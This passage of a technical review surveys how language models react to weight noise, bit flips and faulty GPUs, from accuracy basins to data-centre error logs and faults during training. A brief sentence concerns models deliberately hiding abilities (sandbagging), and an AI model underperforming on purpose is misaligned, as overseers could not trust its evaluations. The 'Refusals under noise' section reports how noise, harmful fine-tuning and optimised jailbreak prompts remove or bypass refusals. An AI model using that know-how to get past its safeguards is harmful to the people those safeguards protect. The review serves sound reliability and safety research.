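All four predictions are within about 16% of the reported values, so the estimate is reasonably accurate for loss even when the noise is not especially small.

### Flat regions and model size

Chen and colleagues added the same absolute amount of noise to every weight and scored the models on completed tasks. Accuracy stayed almost constant up to a certain noise level and then collapsed, a pattern they call a basin. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.88 on programming without noise, 0.86 at σ = 0.002, 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge did not change up to σ = 0.0015.

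Gaps between token scores can produce this shape, because the text stays the same until the noise is strong enough to overcome them. Chen and colleagues argue that this is only part of the explanation, because the models often gave correct answers in different words under noise.

Larger models tolerated more noise. Qwen2.5-0.5B had hardly any flat region, and the 32B model's region was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. The noise had the same absolute size in every model, so the comparison also depends on the size of each model's weights. Peng and colleagues instead scaled the noise to each layer and also found a wider tolerant region in a larger model. However, they measured refusals of harmful requests, not accuracy.

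This differs from the bit-flip results, in which Sun and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and damage. The two findings can both be true, because a larger model may have wider gaps between its token scores, or more ways to reach the same answer, and either would help more against many small errors than against one weight of 10³⁶. Weight noise also changes every weight, so the comparison already accounts for the larger model having more weights exposed to error.

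The width of a basin gives no useful guarantee against bit flips. Chen and colleagues prove that if noisy copies of a model average a score of p, they will still average at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

after any change to the weights of total length d, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their example for Qwen2.5-7B uses p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. A change of length 0.003 lowers the guaranteed score to 0.61. Flipping the sign of a single weight of 0.02 is a change of length 0.04, which lowers it to practically zero, even though such a flip is almost always harmless. The guarantee has to cover the worst possible direction, and random faults rarely come close to that.

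### Training length

Springer and colleagues found that longer training makes a model more sensitive to noise. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added Gaussian noise to the weights. For a given amount of noise, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of training tokens.

Noise could raise perplexity more in models trained for longer partly because they start from a lower perplexity. If noise pushed every model to a perplexity of 100, one that started at 20 would show a larger rise than one that started at 30. But beyond a certain amount of training, models trained for longer also ended up with higher perplexity after noise was added, even though their perplexity without noise was lower.

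Chen and colleagues report the opposite, that basins widen as training continues. This disagreement may arise because the two studies measured different things. Suppose that early in training the correct token leads by 0.5 and noise reduces that lead by 0.6, so the model makes a mistake. Later the lead is 3 and the same noise reduces it by 1.5. The noise has a larger effect on the probabilities, which can change perplexity, but the model still picks the correct token. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by applying both measures to the same series of models.

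The effect may also depend on model size. Springer and colleagues found that OLMo-1B performed worse after fine-tuning if it had first been trained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. This is only indirect evidence about noise, because fine-tuning changes weights in a systematic direction.

There is no comparable evidence on how training length affects a model's response to bit flips. Longer training might make models less tolerant of moderate errors, but it would not change how much flipping the top exponent bit can alter a weight.

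### Noise in one layer at a time

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, used noise to imitate aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. They asked LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters, to name pictures while they applied multiplicative noise to one of the model's 40 layers at a time. The noise affected between 10% and 100% of the layer's units. With 50 random seeds, this came to about 37 million naming attempts. They compared the model's errors with those of 88 patients.

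The researchers used noise with σ from 1.1 to 2.0, so the typical error was larger than the weight itself. At σ = 1.1, about 18% of the affected weights change sign. Even so, the mildest settings reduced correct naming by only about 5 to 10 percentage points, while the most severe left 10–25% of names correct. A model can evidently keep working despite heavy damage to one layer when the other layers are intact and the residual stream carries information past the damaged one.

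The same pictures tended to be hard for both the model and the patients, with a rank correlation of about 0.50. Six of eight response types matched to some degree, including semantic errors such as "dog" for "cat". Errors based on sound, such as "mat" for "cat", did not match, which the researchers had predicted because the model has no stage that processes sounds.

The match was closest when the noise was in layer 22. The correlation measures how closely the model's pattern of errors resembles the patients', not how many errors the model makes, so this result doesn't show that layer 22 is the most fragile. The study therefore can't confirm or contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that computation faults do slightly more harm in the last few blocks.

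Yang and colleagues also describe the decline as smooth and rule out catastrophic effects. Averages over many pictures and seeds would look smooth even if individual answers changed abruptly. Gaussian noise doesn't produce the enormous change in a weight that flipping its top exponent bit can cause, so the absence of sudden collapse here is not evidence that models withstand memory faults.

### Refusals under noise

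Noise can change whether a model refuses harmful requests, as well as its accuracy. Peng and colleagues added noise to the weights of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested whether they would still refuse 80 harmful requests. The models kept refusing within a region around the original weights, which the researchers named the safety basin. Beyond it, refusals disappeared almost in a single step. General ability declined gradually from the start.

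The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which counts gibberish as compliance. They report that the models still wrote fluently after the refusals stopped, so gibberish can't explain the whole drop in refusals. However, a fluent answer to a harmful request isn't necessarily a useful one.

Chen and colleagues later attributed the contrast between refusals and ability to measurement, since Peng and colleagues measured ability with token probabilities but counted each refusal as a yes or no. When Chen and colleagues scored completed tasks instead, ability also had a flat region. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still describes the two patterns as fundamentally different. The width of the safety basin also depends on the threshold researchers choose. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the region in which the share of successful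 harmful requests stays below a threshold, so a stricter threshold gives a narrower basin.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, refusals in Llama and Qwen failed at about the same noise level as basic knowledge, but in Mistral they failed at a much lower level. A Mistral model on a noisy analog chip could therefore pass a knowledge test after losing some of its refusals.

Random noise still does less damage than deliberately chosen weight changes. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction, a very small step in that direction destroyed every ability they measured. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples for ten steps gave a direction with a narrower effect, and moving the weights along it quickly removed the model's refusals but left its other scores intact. Chosen bit flips likewise do more damage than random ones.

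Noise can also protect a model against some attacks. Peng and colleagues took prompts that other researchers had optimised to get past the refusals of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Slight noise in the weights made these prompts much less successful, presumably because they depended on the exact weights. Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker could optimise a prompt against several noisy copies of the model at once.

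### When noise raises a score

Some random changes improve a model on a particular task. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added noise with σ = 0.005 to copies of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often the score rose by a given margin. This happened more often in larger models. Most of the improved copies did better on one task and worse on others.

Luck accounts for some of these gains. If noise left a model's true accuracy at 50% but reshuffled which of 200 questions it answered correctly, its score would rise by 5 percentage points or more about 9% of the time. But luck can't explain all of the gains, because when Gan and Isola selected the best copies on one set of questions and had 50 of them vote on new ones, the results mostly matched or beat those of standard training methods that used the same amount of computation. They found that some of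 the gain came from better reasoning and some from better-formatted answers.

Follow-up studies disagree about what the noise contributes. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) recovered much of the improvement by perturbing a single block. On most reasoning tasks, adding a random bias to the final token scores worked as well as changing the weights, or better. They conclude that the gains come from producing varied answers and then selecting and voting, and that special skills in nearby weights aren't needed to explain them.

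*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models and found the most improved copies where the tolerant region was widest. It also trained small add-on modules on the improved copies' answers to GSM8K problems. These modules kept 48% of the improvement on questions that were not used to choose the copies. A single model can therefore learn at least part of the gain, without any voting.

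These gains help explain why accuracy sometimes rises in fault-injection experiments. Because ordinary models can improve in the same way, a higher score after adding noise is weak evidence that a model was deliberately hiding an ability.

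## Whether injected faults resemble real hardware faults

Researchers flip bits in a model's weights to imitate physical faults in a chip, but real faults often look different. Some crash the program, error correction repairs or reports others, and a defective chip can keep producing wrong results for days. How well the experiments predict the behaviour of real systems therefore depends on how researchers inject the faults and what they assume about the hardware.

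### From software to particle beams

| Method | What researchers do | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software injection | Change a weight or a layer's output | Which matrices, blocks and bits matter, over millions of trials | Crashes, wrong addresses and faults inside a GPU operation |
| Instruction-level injection | Flip a bit in a register that a GPU instruction uses | Crashes and wrong addresses on current GPUs | Faults in circuits that instructions do not control directly, such as schedulers |
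| Circuit simulation | Flip a bit in a simulated chip | How a fault in a circuit reaches an instruction | Large models on current GPUs |
| Beam test | Run a real chip in a particle beam | The combined effect of radiation on every part of the chip | Where each fault occurred; faults from wear or manufacturing defects |

Circuit simulation traces a fault most precisely, but Chai and colleagues point out that it can be orders of magnitude slower than running on a real GPU. Summarising one news article took trillions of instructions on a real GPU. Manufacturers also keep the designs of their newest GPUs secret, so the simulators model older ones.

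In a beam test, engineers expose a working chip to far more neutrons than it would naturally receive. They divide the number of wrong outputs by the number of neutrons that passed through each square centimetre to get the chip's cross-section. If 20 wrong outputs occur after 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre, the cross-section is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. About 13 high-energy neutrons per square centimetre arrive each hour at sea level, so the natural rate is 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ errors per hour, or 2.6 FIT (failures per billion hours). None of the four main studies used a beam, so they measure how a model responds to a fault but not how often radiation causes one.

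### Crashes and wrong addresses

In Chai and colleagues' experiments, the share of failed runs rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight. Silent corruptions increased much more slowly than crashes, possibly because many runs crashed before producing a wrong answer.

The faults seem to have acted almost independently. If each fault had an independent 21.7% chance of causing a failure, eight faults would cause a failure in 85.9% of runs (1 − 0.783⁸), which is very close to the measured rate. This supports the common practice of injecting one fault per run, because researchers can use the single-fault failure rate to estimate the effect of several unrelated faults.

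The type of instruction affects the type of failure. Integer instructions mostly caused crashes, because GPUs use them to calculate memory addresses. Floating-point instructions, which do most of the model's own arithmetic, caused 59% of the silent corruptions. Crashes in GPT-2 more often came from using an address outside the permitted range, while those in Qwen and Llama more often came from referring to a register that did not exist. Chai and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Llama rely more on fused operations, which combine several steps into one GPU program and use registers more heavily.

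Of the 200 silent corruptions examined, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses. In one example, a flipped bit changed an address, and the GPU wrote a correct result to the wrong place. Such an error can corrupt two locations, because the intended one keeps its old value and the other is overwritten. Flipping a bit in a weight or a layer's output does not reproduce this kind of error.

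Software injection can therefore imitate the main cause of silent corruption but not most failures. Wrong numbers caused about 5% of all failed single-fault runs if the 200 corruptions came from all six models combined, or about 27% if each model had 200. The crashes that injection misses matter less to someone who wants to know whether an answer is trustworthy, because the operator can see a crash and run the prompt again.

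### Single flips, double flips and error correction

Huang and colleagues tested their choice of single-bit memory faults by also flipping two bits in the same weight. Phi averaged 63.97% accuracy over 13 tasks with single flips and 61.92% with double flips, a difference they describe as slightly lower resilience.

Phi's average score on the 13 tasks is 65.54% without faults. Single flips lowered it by 1.57 points and double flips by 3.62, which is 2.3 times as much. This is close to the expected factor of two, because two random flips hit the top exponent bit twice as often as one. The choice between single and double flips can therefore explain a twofold difference in average damage between studies, but not a tenfold one.

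It also matters little whether the two flips are in the same weight. The chance of hitting at least one top exponent bit is 12.5% if they are, and 1 − (15/16)² = 12.1% if they are in different weights.

A more serious problem is that ECC normally reports a double flip, whereas Sun and colleagues let the model continue with the damaged weight. On NVIDIA's A100 and H100 data-centre GPUs, error containment ends the programs that are using the faulty address and lets the others continue. A double flip in a weight would therefore normally stop the model instead of letting it write nonsense.

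Sun and colleagues' memory-fault results still apply to hardware without ECC and to faults that get past it. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) explain in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that ECC cannot catch errors that arise during computation or on unprotected communication paths, and that it is ineffective against three or more flipped bits. It can treat three flips as one and change a bit that was correct. No study cited here measures how often this happens to the weights of a working language model.

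### What data-centre records show

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines 855 days of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The logs show 32 double-bit memory errors across 848 A40 and A100 GPUs, or one per 544,000 GPU-hours (62 years of running a single GPU). They leave out corrected single-bit errors, so they do not show how often individual bits flip.

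The double-bit errors affected only six GPUs, and most occurred while engineers were still testing the system. The GPUs also replaced faulty rows of memory with spare ones 95 times. A replacement follows either one double-bit error or two single-bit errors at the same address. With only 32 double-bit errors in the logs, at least 63 of the replacements must have followed repeated single-bit errors. Particles striking at random would almost never hit the same address twice, so weak memory cells probably caused these repeated errors.

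Injection studies assume that faults occur at uniformly random locations. This is reasonable for estimating average damage, because a weak memory cell is about as likely to hold one weight as another. It is less realistic for faults over time, because a weak cell that stays in use can corrupt the same weight again even after a reload restores the correct value.

A revised version under the same title (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs over 11.7 million GPU-hours. Memory errors occurred 3.2 times as often per GPU on the H100s as on the A100s, perhaps partly because larger memories have more bits that can fail. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Papka, Gropp and colleagues, 2025) studies a larger set of logs, covering 67.77 million GPU-hours on 10,693 A100s in three supercomputers. At Delta's rate, logs of that size would contain about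 125 double-bit errors.

In the first version of the study, Cui and colleagues found that other hardware in Delta's GPUs failed about 30 times as often as memory. That comparison leaves out 38,905 memory errors that the GPUs failed to contain, 99% of which came from a single GPU. The most vulnerable component was a small processor that manages the GPU, and more than 99% of its errors made the GPU unusable. This fits Chai and colleagues' finding that crashes are more common than silent errors, but the logs contain only errors that the system detected, so they could not have shown silent errors to be more common.

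Evidence on silent corruption comes mainly from operators who found wrong results and traced them to a machine. Ma, Pei and colleagues (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025) cite early reports by engineers at Meta (*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, 2021) and Google (*Cores That Don't Count*, 2021). They link the problem to defects in particular devices, which produce errors only at certain temperatures or levels of use.

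Ma and colleagues also note that Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta used 16,384 GPUs, so its rate was one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The same run had 72 uncorrectable memory errors, 12 times as many. The true rate of silent corruption could be higher, because Meta could count only the cases it discovered.

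### From a failure rate to a served model

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on its own GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. The 16-bit weights take up 16 gigabytes, or 40% of that memory. At Delta's rate, the 1,000 GPUs would average one double-bit error every 23 days, and one in the weights every 57 days. ECC would normally report the error, and the operator would restart the affected copy.

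If ECC never reported such an error, the damage would depend on how long the faulty weight stayed in use. With the earlier assumptions of five answers per second, a daily reload and a 13% chance of distorted output, the average fault would distort about 28,000 answers. The operator's 1,000 copies would produce about 24 billion answers in 57 days, so roughly one in 870,000 would be distorted. About once every 14 months, one copy would fail for around half a day, producing nearly all of the distorted answers.

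This estimate is rough, because Delta's errors came from a few GPUs and mostly from the testing period, but it is enough to show how extreme some injection experiments are. Two wrong bits in 40 gigabytes of memory is a bit error rate of about 6 × 10⁻¹². Liu and Chen used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 50 million times higher. Their trials help to identify dangerous bits and test defences, but they do not represent conditions on a normal GPU with ECC.

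At the rate Meta discovered silent corruptions, the same 1,000 GPUs would have one silent corruption about every five months. Each could do more harm than a single injected computation fault, because a defective chip may produce wrong results many times before anyone removes it.

### What defective machines do to training

The most direct evidence about real faults comes from 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. Ma and colleagues trained the same language model on a faulty machine and a healthy one at the same time. They set up the computation to give identical results on all healthy machines, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

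To measure individual errors, researchers compared the output of each attention and feed-forward part with the correct output, then overwrote any faulty results with the correct ones. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. The worst got 2.9% of the values in attention outputs wrong, while another made only about seven errors per quadrillion values, and only when calculating gradients in the feed-forward parts. The errors often came in bursts, with long periods of correct results in between.

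The errors on the defective machines seem much smaller than those from flipping a top exponent bit. For each test, Ma and colleagues averaged the relative error over the wrong values. The highest average was 9.6 × 10¹² times the correct value on one machine and below 8,000 times on each of the others. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small bfloat16 number usually multiplies it by about 3 × 10³⁸, and an error that large would dominate any of these averages. Bit-flip experiments may therefore overstate how often defective chips produce extreme values. However, the sample could include too few machines that produce infinities, since they are easier to notice and may be removed sooner.

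These errors can last during training because they can affect the gradients, which an optimiser uses to update the weights. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next tokens. In the backward pass, the training program calculates the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Even on the worst machine, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

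The weights on the faulty machines gradually moved away from those on the healthy machine, although the training loss looked nearly identical. On most machines the weights drifted at similar speeds, even though the machines' error rates differed greatly. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights quickly diverged too. Ma and colleagues conclude that a small error can change the course of training, and that normal training then moves the weights further apart.

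Different weights do not necessarily make a worse model. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six multiple-choice tasks. On CosmosQA, a reading test, changing the random order of the training examples altered 6.7% of the answers, and the faults on most machines altered no more than that. But on some machines the loss jumped. The model recovered when this happened mid-training, but on one machine it happened near the end, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 90.79% on the healthy machine. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers.

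Checksums on matrix multiplication, the kind of protection that Huang and colleagues tested, did not reliably detect the errors. Altenbernd and colleagues take this as a sign that the defects were outside the matrix-multiplication circuits. If so, the injection studies may focus on the wrong part of the chip. Sun and colleagues inject faults only into linear layers because these make up most of the computation (94% in Llama-2-7B with 1,024 tokens), but the circuits that do the most computation are not necessarily the defective ones.

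Measuring the faults also changed how often they occurred. One machine produced errors at every training step when the researchers compared results once per step, but only rarely when they compared them for every attention and feed-forward part. The extra checks slowed the machine down, and lighter use seems to have made it fail less often. Injecting faults at random times does not capture this dependence on workload.

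### Injecting faults during training

Altenbernd and colleagues injected repeated faults while training Llama-type models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU. They flipped a bit in an input register just before a matrix-multiplication instruction and restored it afterwards. As in the inference experiments, only flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss.

Faults in the backward pass did far more harm than faults in the forward pass. The gradient's norm (its length) was normally about 2, but backward faults raised it to as much as 10¹⁹ and occasionally to infinity. A backward fault corrupts the gradients directly, while a forward fault affects the weights only through the gradients calculated later.

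Training programs usually limit such spikes with gradient clipping. If the gradient's norm ‖g‖ exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies the gradient by τ/‖g‖. With τ = 1 and a norm of 10¹⁹, the clipped gradient has a norm of 1 but consists almost entirely of the error. If the norm is infinite, the factor becomes zero and the program discards the whole batch of examples. When a training run combines gradients from thousands of GPUs, one faulty GPU could waste a step for all of them.

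The optimiser can also prolong the damage. AdamW, the one used here, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v), and changes the weight in proportion to m/√v. At each step, the new gradient contributes 10% of m and its square contributes 0.1% of v. Suppose a weight's gradient is usually about 0.001 and a fault raises it to 1 for one step. Then m jumps to about 0.1 and √v to about 0.03, so the weight moves about three times as far as it would with a steady gradient. The error in m fades within a few dozen steps, but √v stays too large for thousands of steps, which makes later updates to that weight too small.

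When the researchers trained the smallest model for 1,000 steps, its final loss depended strongly on how often faults occurred. The loss was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with faults at every step, 4.77 with faults in one step out of 10, and 4.33 with faults in one step out of 100. It was also 4.30 with faults in one step out of 1,000, so an isolated faulty step had no measurable effect.

In longer runs of 10,000 steps, the faults started about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps each. The researchers also tested a detector that repeats a step when the size of the weight updates changes suddenly.

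| Model | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350M | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3B | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. Altenbernd and colleagues call these runs stress tests, because faults were much more frequent than in real training. They also chose the parts of the backward pass and the bits where faults did the most damage but usually didn't produce NaN, so a random fault would do less damage.

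The detector added roughly 1% to the training time. The table shows complete recovery, but the researchers switched off fault injection while the program repeated a step, and a defective GPU could make another error during the repeat.
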